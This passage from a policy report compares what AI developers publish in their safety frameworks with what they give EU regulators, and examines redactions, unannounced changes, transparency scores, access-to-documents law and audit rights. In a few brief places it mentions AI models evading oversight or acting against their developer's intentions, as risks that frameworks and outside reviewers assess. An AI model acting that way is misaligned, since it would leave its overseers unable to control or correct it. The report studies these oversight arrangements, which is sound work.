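| Harmful manipulation | Not a separate risk | One of four main risks |
| Redaction of publications | Possible, with fuller versions for some readers | Not mentioned |

Only the December edition of these documents mentions possible redactions. xAI wrote that it "may redact information from our publications" to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property, and that it might give unredacted versions to government agencies or vetted outside testers. The passage covers publications xAI might make, such as test results and staff surveys, and does not identify anything xAI had removed from the framework. "Intellectual property" is broader than the trade secrets that SB 53 lets a developer protect,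 since it includes patents and copyright.

The June edition does add some material. xAI commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year and sets out how it analyses each risk. It also plans to protect its systems against state-sponsored attackers, whereas in December it claimed only to be secure against a "motivated non-state actor". It will record the details in a separate "Security Goal" document, which the framework describes but does not reproduce.

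xAI's June revision replaced numerical conditions for release with a general standard. This looks like a material modification, which SB 53 requires a developer to justify publicly. Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation of the revision. xAI may have posted a justification that Zhu missed, or it may not consider the changes material.

The June edition also fits California's list of ten subjects less well than the December one. In December, xAI wrote that it reviewed risks such as "oversight evasion" before using a model extensively in-house, and it cited independent assessments of its models' cyber capabilities. The June edition has no equivalent of either passage, although SB 53 requires a framework to cover both internal use and outside assessment. xAI could argue that its general promise to assess risks before "the use of the model" includes internal use, but outside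 assessment would still be missing unless xAI covers it in a separate document for California.

xAI writes that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but its framework lists no tiers. OpenAI had published the same sentence a month earlier in a document that does set out tiers. xAI may have adopted the wording without the tiers, or the tiers may be in a longer version for the AI Office.

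### Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) shares its title with OpenAI's document but is a single framework for several regimes. Microsoft traces it to the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the text also names the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These laws help determine which models Microsoft tests. If a model falls under their frontier requirements, Microsoft first screens it for general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If the model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft then assesses it more deeply and rates it from low to critical on five dangerous capabilities.

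Microsoft gives specific numbers for parts of this process. It also screens a model after fine-tuning that uses more than a third of the base model's computing power, and it normally picks screening tests on which the best models score below 70 percent. It describes the dangerous levels in words because it considers the science too young for fixed scores. An attacker would gain little from the numbers or the descriptions, so Microsoft would have little reason to redact them.

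When one document has to serve both purposes, a voluntary promise can be reduced to the legal minimum, as also happened in the February 2026 edition. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve, which matches the annual review that the laws require. Its changelog, as Zhu quotes it, calls this "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and doesn't mention that the reviews became less frequent.

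The latest frameworks from Google DeepMind and Meta in Zhu's collection date from April 2026. The collection has separate compliance documents only for Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google DeepMind and Meta appear to rely on one public framework each. Zhu does not report whether either framework names the laws it is meant to comply with or mentions a confidential supplement.

Google DeepMind has published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. By Zhu's count, that revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. Google has signed the EU Code, so the AI Office should have access to the full version, whether or not it differs from the public one.

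The second version of Meta's framework, now called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, is much longer than OpenAI's and has its changelog on page 44. Zhu counts 57 new commitments, more than in any other revision in the study. Meta also relaxed its response to a "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and it listed that change openly. Because Meta has not signed the Code, it has not promised the AI Office a fuller copy.

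### The search for redactions

The table covers the five documents whose stated legal purpose is clearest. For Microsoft, the last two columns refer to its chapters on capabilities, evaluation and mitigations.

| Document | Laws or codes named | Marked redaction | Confidential supplement or fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, July 2026 | SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", in the December 2025 announcement | None reported | None reported |
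| OpenAI, May 2026 | SB 53, EU AI Act and Code | None | Fuller framework for the EU |
| xAI, December 2025 | SB 53 | None | Possible unredacted versions of other publications |
| xAI, June 2026 | EU AI Act and Code | None | Separate Security Goal |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | None | None |

Zhu collected 43 editions and re-uploads of frameworks from twelve developers and mentions no redacted passages in them. The study looked for changes between editions, so this is weaker evidence than a search for redactions would be. But a redaction that complies with SB 53 comes with a description, so a reader should normally notice it.

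One explanation is that these developers had nothing to withhold at this level of detail, since sensitive material tends to be in reports on particular models or risks. Anthropic seems to expect this. The contents page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists a section called "Publication and Redactions", which concerns the company's Risk Reports and not the policy itself.

The other explanation is omission, which can be hard to detect. xAI's December text has two numerical conditions for release, the names of four tests and a list of weapon-making steps. Its June text leaves these out, with no black bar or label to mark the gaps. xAI may have dropped them because they were out of date or because the Code called for a different structure, so the change does not prove that it wanted to hide them.

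Google DeepMind made similar cuts in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Version 2.0 had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI development, with "2x" the rate of 2020–2024 as an example. Version 3.0 drops the number and refers to "historical rates" instead. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", as Zhu records. Given the timing, the law's redaction rule is unlikely to have been the main reason for the cuts. Developers had other motives for writing in general terms, such as wanting to stay flexible.

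A checklist can reveal what a framework leaves out, even when no redaction is marked. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, score developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A low score shows that the public text lacks something a careful risk manager would include, but not whether the developer has an unpublished written rule on the subject.

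### What the AI Office's copies might add

The AI Office's copies of the frameworks are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much they differ from the published versions. The public knows that OpenAI has a fuller document, but not whether the other signatories' copies differ from their published versions at all.

The Code's requirements give a partial indication of what the full versions contain. If Measure 1.1 requires something that a signatory's public text lacks, the full version should contain it. The table applies this reasoning to OpenAI and xAI.

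| Required in the full version | OpenAI, May 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers | For three of the four main risks | None |
| Forecast of when models will exceed the highest tier reached so far | None | None |
| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons for choosing them | Two examples, no reasons | Four examples, no reasons |
| Who is responsible for managing the risks | Two OpenAI companies, an Irish board and an advisory group | "Risk owners", without titles |

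The missing forecasts are the clearest sign of withheld text. Both companies have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so both should have given the AI Office a forecast that the public has not seen. Alternatively, a company may never have written one, in which case its full version falls short of the Code. An outsider cannot tell which is true, but an official with the full version could check in minutes.

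Even if the AI Office has everything on the list, its copies might not be much longer than the public ones. Forecasts for four risks could fit on a page, and the Code requires only a "high-level description" of safeguards. But OpenAI's fuller framework could be several times as long as its 20-page summary.

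## What outsiders lose

The public mostly loses the reasoning behind a framework. California requires large developers to publish what they will do about a dangerous model, but not why they chose their thresholds, when they expect to cross the next one, or whether they have broken their own rules. Signatories to the EU Code must put all three in writing, though the public may never see them. Apart from any withholding, developers also change commitments in public frameworks without announcing it, and many of these frameworks contain little detail.

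### The two frameworks compared

The EU requirements in the table come from Zacherl's reproduction of the Code, and the Californian ones come from the enacted text of SB 53.

| Subject | EU framework, for the AI Office | California framework, for anyone, less redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Measurable tiers for each main risk, including one the model has not reached | How the developer defines and assesses its thresholds |
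| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | A justification of the criteria | Not required |
| When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Estimated dates or probabilities, with assumptions | Not required |
| When lighter tests take place between full assessments | Trigger points, with reasons | Not required |
| Safeguards | High-level description for each tier | How the developer applies them, based on test results |
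| Outsiders' role | Whether and how they influence decisions to proceed | How they help assess risks and safeguards |
| Breaches of the framework | A record in a separate assessment, which the AI Office may have to request | Not required |
| Changes | A changelog for every update | The new text and a justification, for material changes |
| Outside standards | Nothing specific | How the developer builds them into the framework |
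| Internal use of models | Part of the general duty to assess risks from use | A separate description, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |
| Harmful manipulation | Required | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |

Without a forecast, the public has less time to prepare. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office in May that it expects to reach its third biological tier by September. The AI Office can immediately ask whether the safeguards for that tier are ready. Someone reading the company's Californian framework might learn what those safeguards are, but not that the company expects to need them within four months. Outsiders also can't judge the forecast afterwards. If a developer predicted 2029 but reached the tier in 2027, only people who had read the prediction would know that it had misjudged its own progress.

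A justification would let outsiders judge whether a threshold is strict. Suppose a developer's biological safeguards take effect when a model scores 60 percent on a virology test. If expert virologists average 90 percent, the safeguards start well before the model matches them, but if the experts average 50 percent, the model could outperform them before any safeguard is due. A signatory has to defend its choice of threshold to the AI Office, which would be hard without such a comparison. In California, it can publish the 60 percent threshold without justifying it.

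Even the AI Office may have to ask for a signatory's record of its breaches, and a large developer in California doesn't have to disclose a breach at all. A careful reader might still notice if the developer skipped a biological test, because its transparency report on the model has to summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework.

California gives the public some things that the EU Code does not, most importantly the framework itself, which people in Europe can read too. It also gives the public the developer's reasons for material changes and a description of each redaction. The separate entry on internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before any customer has access to it.

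Some developers fall outside the Californian rule because SB 53 has a higher computing threshold than the AI Act and also a revenue test. A signatory below either limit may have to give the AI Office a full framework while the public gets nothing.

### The reports on individual models compared

The difference is larger for reports on individual models, because California asks mainly for summaries.

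| Subject | EU Model Report, for the AI Office | California transparency report, for anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All results relevant to the risks, with the scoring method and any human scores for comparison | A summary |
| Samples of the model's answers | At least five random ones from each relevant test, and more on request | None |
| Reasons for going ahead | A detailed justification, what would undermine it, and how the company decided | None |
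| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, and the access and resources they had | How far they were involved |
| Effect of safeguards | A comparison of the risks with safeguards and with the model's full abilities drawn out | Nothing specific |
| Contact for the public | Nothing specific | A way for any person to reach the developer |

The samples let the AI Office check whether a score is misleading, which a member of the public who sees only the score cannot do. Suppose a model refused 30 percent of the questions in a virology test and the developer marked every refusal wrong. The score would understate what the model knows. Five random samples would include at least one refusal about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7^5). If the model refused only 5 percent of the questions, that chance would fall to about 23 percent, but the refusals would also distort the score less.

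A company's reasons for going ahead with a release matter most when a test result is close to the threshold. If the threshold is 60 percent and the model scores 58, the AI Office should learn why the company considers a two-point gap enough and what would change its mind, such as a new search tool that raised the score. The Californian framework has to describe how the company reviews test results before a release, so the public learns the procedure but not the company's reasons for going ahead. The company can add those reasons to its system card, and SB 53 encourages fuller disclosure but does not require it.

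### Changes that developers do not announce

Public commitments can also disappear without anyone withholding them. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu measured how often this happens, using 43 framework editions and re-uploads from twelve developers. Seven of the developers had published at least two editions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions of their frameworks.

A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, whether firmly ("we will") or loosely ("we may"). Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strong it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result. The next step was to look for each material change in the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Each one falls into one of three groups:

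- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- **Partly announced:** the account identifies the commitment or its general class, but not what happened to it.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change even by class.

Microsoft's revision of February 2026 shows how the measure works. Zhu found 21 material changes, of which Microsoft announced 3, partly announced 5 and left 13 silent. The move to yearly reviews is one of the partly announced changes. The strict rate counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not:

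- Strict rate: (13 + 5) ÷ 21 = 86 percent
- Lenient rate: 13 ÷ 21 = 62 percent

The table gives the rates for all eight revisions that came with an account.

| Revision | Words in the developer's account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
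| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

These averages leave out xAI, which made another 88 material changes across four revisions and published no account of them. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the strict rate to 71 percent and the lenient rate to 43 percent.

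Even long summaries of changes could omit important ones. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but did not fully identify two-thirds of the changes. For example, it did not mention dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's changelog for version 2 has twelve numbered items, but none mentions that OpenAI weakened its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to a discretionary clause on outside testing.

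Developers have also replaced files without changing the version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, of which only Meta's contained material differences. Meta narrowed its framework so that it no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones.

#### Whether weakenings are harder to see

Among existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared, or moved to a companion document or a non-binding section. This figure excludes 173 new commitments; with those included, weakenings and removals are just under half of all material changes. A new commitment may not make up for a lost one, but the 75 percent figure alone would give too bleak a picture of a revision like Meta's, which mostly added commitments.

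By the strict measure, developers were silent about 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening in some form as a strengthening, but less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening than that it was a strengthening. The pattern appears in seven of the eight revisions, though some of these contain only two or four strengthenings, too few to show much on their own.

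Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything. People who write changelogs may be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

#### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model assisted with the first round, and Claude models carried out the reliability checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table. The models may share blind spots that a human reader would not have, and Zhu both wrote the rules and settled the disagreements.

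The lenient rate looks less stable than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined 249 disputed items, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty items and nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material. Their agreement on how well the developer had announced the change was lower, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements about announcement were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

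The rates also depend on what is counted. When Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The general finding that developers leave a large share of changes unclear is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 64 percent.

The study measures unexplained changes in public texts, not redaction, so a developer's silent revision rate doesn't show how much of its framework it withholds. A developer could black out half its framework and still have a rate of zero. Zhu's method also can't detect changes inside withheld text, because it needs both the old and the new wording.

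As a remedy, Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all additions and deletions would provide most of this information. Anthropic published one for the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, and it showed all five material changes, including two that the prose accounts had left unclear or omitted. Readers can make a similar comparison themselves if the old edition is still available, but they can't do so for the compliance framework editions that Anthropic has withdrawn.

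SB 53's duty to justify material changes has not yet produced clearer accounts. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. This is weak evidence about the law, because 86 of the 239 later changes come from Anthropic's voluntary policy rather than the document it wrote for California.

### What scores of public documents can show

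Zhu's study covers changes to frameworks, while *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues, covers their contents. It scores twelve public frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the people who do so. One criterion is whether the developer states the maximum risk it will accept in each domain, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

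The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with a quotation and reasons for the score. They marked down discretionary wording, so "we may consider" earned less than "we will". They weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four areas equal weight. Two researchers made the first assessments and two others checked them for consistency.

Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI scored 33 percent. A framework that combined the best existing treatment of every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The third-highest score, 24 percent, went to G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework was written with help from SaferAI, the organisation behind the study.

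Risk analysis was the weakest area. No developer stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. None scored above 10 percent for setting a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them. Developers also scored poorly on finding unknown risks, and on safeguards against loss of control, where the median was 6 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors.

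xAI scored zero for its measures to protect model weights because its framework claimed only "appropriate information security standards". It may have had weak protections, or strong ones that it described in internal documents. Amazon scored 74 percent on the same criterion, with nearly three pages on its security, including the encryption standards it uses. An outsider can tell that Amazon disclosed more, but not that its weights are safer. The reverse error is possible too, since a company can earn a high score for promises it does not keep.

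Stelling and colleagues accept this limit. They chose practices that they think a developer ought to publish, so they treat an omission as a fault in the framework regardless of what the company does internally. This approach is fair for most of the criteria. Security is a poor explanation for omitting the maximum risk a company will accept, since publishing it would not help a thief or a terrorist. Security better explains gaps in the description of weight protection.

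The scores are also becoming outdated, since at least six of the twelve developers have revised their frameworks, including Anthropic, whose score is for version 2.2. The study is therefore most useful as a baseline from before SB 53 took effect.

#### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, is a broader measure of what companies disclose about their models and business practices. It rates developers on 100 indicators, including training data, risks and environmental impact. Thirteen companies averaged 40 out of 100 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes this as a significant fall from the year before.

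Part of that fall may come from changes to the index. The team added new indicators and made several others harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It also rated four companies for the first time. Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*. Without those two, the average would be about 45.

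The same article reports that xAI shared no information on its models' risks or how it reduces them. xAI had already published a safety framework by then, so the index presumably gives credit for information about particular models, not for general policies. Outsiders may therefore be able to read a company's framework without learning how the company applied it.

The index relies partly on the companies' cooperation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven of the thirteen companies submitted their own reports and that the team compiled the rest, including those for Anthropic and xAI. Fourteen companies submitted reports for the 2024 edition, and some disclosed new information in them, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Those that did had evidently kept some information private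 until asked, even though they were willing to publish it, which makes it harder to assume that everything companies leave out needs to stay secret.

### Uses that fail without the withheld text

Researchers who compare developers need to know how hard each one's tests are, since a threshold of 40 percent on an easy test may be no stricter than 60 percent on a harder one. Without the test questions, or at least human experts' scores on them, researchers can only compare documents, and the ranking depends on which documents they count. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks beyond frameworks, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20.

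Replicating an evaluation takes even more information. A researcher needs the questions, the scoring rules and the developer's method of drawing out the model's full abilities. Testing the released model is a poor substitute, because its safeguards may block answers to the dangerous questions. Until its June 2026 revision, xAI's framework named four public tests that outsiders could at least run.

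To check whether a developer follows its framework, outsiders need to know the rule and have evidence of what the company did. They can do this when the rule is a promise to publish something. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. But outsiders could not check a rule that two engineers must approve any copy of the model's weights. They would not know to ask about the rule if it were withheld, and even if it were public, they would still need the company's access records. Publishing the full framework would therefore only partly restore outsiders' ability to check compliance.

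The public can hold a company to a commitment only if people can read its exact wording. Customers and journalists cannot quote a rule in withheld text, even if it legally binds the developer. Early in 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4. The model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final framework in August no longer contained those thresholds. If xAI had given the draft only to a regulator, the public could not have known that the company had dropped thresholds its model had already exceeded.

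## Who else can read or check the withheld text

At present, hardly anyone outside a developer and the AI Office has a right to read withheld text. The main exception will begin in 2028, when Illinois will require large developers to let independent auditors read their unredacted frameworks. Members of the public can ask the European Commission for a framework, but it has several grounds for refusing. The same request to California would fail because the state has no copy. Employees can take withheld text to officials, though seldom to the press.

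### Asking the European Commission for a framework

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in the EU, a right to documents that the Commission holds. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the right covers frameworks that developers have sent to the office. Requesters do not have to give a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer, and anyone it refuses can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU's General Court.

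The right covers only documents the Commission holds, and the Code of Practice gives the AI Office "access" to a framework, which may not mean a copy. If officials read the text on a portal the developer controls, the Commission could argue that it has nothing to release. Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, so they may delete older editions.

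If the Commission does hold a copy, it has to consider several exceptions:

- **Commercial interests.** It must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The same override applies. This exception could cover a framework that the AI Office is examining for a possible breach.
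- **Public security.** There is no override, so even a strong public interest could not secure the release of, say, questions about growing a dangerous virus.

If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

Article 78 of the AI Act supports refusing public access, since it requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, other confidential business information, public security and its own investigations. But it does not exempt AI Act files from Regulation 1049/2001, the EU law on public access to documents, and EU courts usually try to apply two such laws together. It is unclear how much the Commission would have to explain a refusal. For files from cartel and merger investigations, the courts let it presume that release would do harm, without examining each document. The Commission could claim the same presumption for AI Act files, but there is no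 known ruling on that, or on any request for a safety framework.

#### PTC Therapeutics v EMA

*PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in January 2020, is the closest guide to how a developer's objections might fare. Another drug company had asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a clinical study report on PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The agency decided to release the report with some details removed, such as batch numbers and dates that might identify patients. PTC sued, arguing that the agency should have presumed the whole report confidential.

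The Court of Justice disagreed. An institution may rely on a presumption of confidentiality where one exists but does not have to. A company that objects must explain how releasing particular passages would harm it, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical.

Under that approach, a developer could not protect its whole framework by calling it commercially sensitive. In the earlier example, it would have to make separate cases for withholding the 60 percent biological threshold, the rule that two of five engineers must approve any copy of the weights, and the forecast for September 2027. It could justify withholding the forecast until the model was on sale, but it would struggle to show how a rival could use the threshold without the test.

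The ruling mainly protects an AI Office that chooses to be open, so it is of limited help to a member of the public. In PTC's case, the agency wanted to release the report and the company tried to stop it. If the AI Office wanted to refuse access, and the courts allowed it a presumption, *PTC* would not stop it from relying on that presumption.

The case also took more than four years from request to final judgment. Anthropic issued four editions of its compliance framework in about seven months, so a requester who won in court might receive a text that the developer had long since replaced.

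#### The public-interest override

A requester who relies on the public interest has to show why the particular document should be released, which can be hard. A general appeal to transparency is rarely enough. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, asked an EU agency for documents on iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded AI research project that tested automated lie detection for border checks. In 2021 the General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal but let it withhold other material to protect the companies' commercial interests. The court accepted that the public had an interest in debating such technology, but thought the project's published results could serve that interest. Breyer lost his appeal in 2023. The Commission could likewise answer a request for a framework by pointing to the developer's public summary.

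EU law gives the public stronger rights to environmental information. It presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment, and in 2019 the General Court relied on that rule when it annulled refusals to release safety studies on the weedkiller glyphosate. The rule comes from legislation, and the AI Act has no equivalent. A requester could still argue that the public has at least as much at stake in a model that might help someone cause a pandemic.

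A narrower request might do better, such as asking which signatories have given the AI Office a framework, on what dates, and whether each sent a confidential document or only a public link. A company would struggle to explain how those facts could help a rival or an attacker. The answers would show whether the AI Office has fuller versions from developers other than OpenAI, which outsiders currently cannot tell.

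### Public records requests in California and New York

California's Public Records Act covers writings that a public agency prepares, owns, uses or retains. The developer keeps the withheld framework text, so the Act does not reach it. The state could truthfully answer a request by saying that it has no such record, and would not have to defend a refusal.

SB 53's own exemptions cover documents that the state receives: incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees. The California Legislature justified them with a finding that these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Withheld framework text needed no exemption because the law does not require anyone to file it.

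California could still obtain some of that text, but anyone who requested it from the state would have little chance of getting it. If an employee sent a redacted passage to the Attorney General, the exemption for employee reports would keep it from the public. If the Attorney General obtained the passage in an investigation, the Public Records Act's general exemption for investigation files would probably apply.

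New York's Freedom of Information Law is broader, covering both information an agency keeps and information someone else keeps "with or for" an agency. In 1995 the state's highest court held that a list of college textbooks was a public agency's record even though a separate company running the campus bookstore held it. The list stayed confidential under another exemption. A requester could argue that a developer keeps its removed text for the state because the RAISE Act requires it to retain the text for five years. The argument is weak because the developer wrote the text for its own use, and DIGIT, the office that implements the Act, has no express right to collect it.

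This would change if DIGIT adopted a rule requiring developers to file full frameworks. The confidentiality clause in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mention frameworks, so DIGIT would need to use the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Law to withhold them. These exemptions protect trade secrets, commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, and information that could endanger someone's life or safety. DIGIT would have to justify using an exemption, and a requester could challenge it in court. A filing rule meant for officials could therefore give the public its first realistic chance in either state to contest a redaction. That would give developers another reason to oppose the rule, and DIGIT might prefer to inspect frameworks without keeping copies.

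### Auditors

#### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 7 July 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. Developers must also publish a framework under Illinois law starting in 2028.

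Auditors will be able to read the full version under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which gives them access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act". A developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises, forbid copying and note-taking, and bind them to confidentiality, but it cannot withhold redacted passages from them.

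Section 10 of the Act requires a developer to follow its framework and to make only necessary redactions. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with that section, and therefore has to consider the redactions, even though the Act's list of contents for the audit report does not mention them. If a developer had removed an embarrassing passage and claimed the redaction was for cybersecurity, the auditor could read the passage and report the false claim as a material deviation. The auditor could also ask for access records to check whether two engineers had approved every copy of the model's weights.

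The audit tests only compliance, so an auditor could confirm that a developer applied its 60 percent threshold without considering whether 60 percent was too high. The auditor's right to unredacted versions may not cover a separate, longer document, such as the Safety & Security Framework that OpenAI wrote for the EU. To see it, the auditor would have to show that it was reasonably necessary for the audit. If a detail appears in an internal manual but not in the framework, the developer has made no commitment to it that the auditor could test.

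#### What Illinois auditors' findings add to the public record

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Both can also request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact it then too, so an auditor will have a right to read more than the Illinois government does.

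The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from the state's Freedom of Information Act if officials obtain them. Legislators evidently expected this to happen sometimes, perhaps during an investigation or a lawsuit.

The developer redacts the report on its own conduct. It cannot lawfully remove a finding merely because the finding is unwelcome, since the permitted grounds are the same as for frameworks. But a finding about a secret may be hard to describe without revealing the secret. For example, the report could safely say that the developer had no valid reason to redact the sentence on page 12, but explaining why the sentence posed no danger might reveal its contents.

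The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. The Act bars either from having a financial interest in the other and forbids fees that depend on the result, but it does not stop a developer from hiring a more lenient firm the following year. However, the published report must include the auditor's methods, the kind of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, so readers have some basis for judging how thorough the audit was.

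An Illinois audit could help officials elsewhere. If a developer posts the same framework for every state, the Illinois auditor will have read the passages the developer withholds from Californians. A published finding that a redaction was unjustified would give California's Attorney General some evidence to challenge it, which the office may otherwise lack.

#### California

California enacted two laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to be audited. AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may check an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law. They must be independent and cannot assess their own work.

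AB 1405 gives auditors no right to see unredacted text. The audit report must identify any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to the auditor, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). If a developer showed an auditor only its published framework, the report should therefore list that as a gap if it was material. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The public would see the auditor's registration details and standard procedures, though the auditor may redact trade secrets from them.

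SB 813 creates a more select group called independent verification organizations. The same agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. Each designated organization reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods. It can redact those reports on much the same grounds as SB 53 allows, with a description of what it removed. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a clause confirming that no developer has to hire one of these organizations or undergo an audit to operate in California.

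| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Can the auditor insist on the full version? | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives the audit report? | The developer, then the state in redacted form | The developer | Not specified |
| What must the developer publish? | A summary and the redacted report | Nothing | Nothing |

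A developer that expected lawsuits might still volunteer for an audit, because under SB 813 an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The developer could hire a verifier and agree by contract to show it the full framework. California would then have some independent checking of withheld text, but only at companies that wanted it. To match Illinois, legislators would have to add a duty to undergo audits and a right to read unredacted documents.

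### Reviewers whom developers invite

Some developers have already shown outsiders material they withheld from the public. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act against the company's intentions in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the report with access to text that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

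An outside reviewer who has read the withheld text can give readers an independent opinion on whether it supports the developer's conclusion. For a framework, the reviewer might say that a redacted security control exists, is stricter than the published summary suggests, and would help a thief if published. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer depend only on the company.

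Since February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for external reviewers, in some circumstances, to see unredacted or minimally redacted versions of the company's Risk Reports, which cover the risks of its models and the safeguards in place. The provision does not give anyone access to any fuller text that may exist of the compliance framework that California can enforce.

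The developer decides whether to invite a reviewer, what to show and what the reviewer may publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication, as METR disclosed. A favourable review is much stronger evidence if the reviewer was free to publish an unfavourable one. To weigh a review, readers need to know who had final approval of the text and whether the reviewer saw everything or only a selection.

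### Employees

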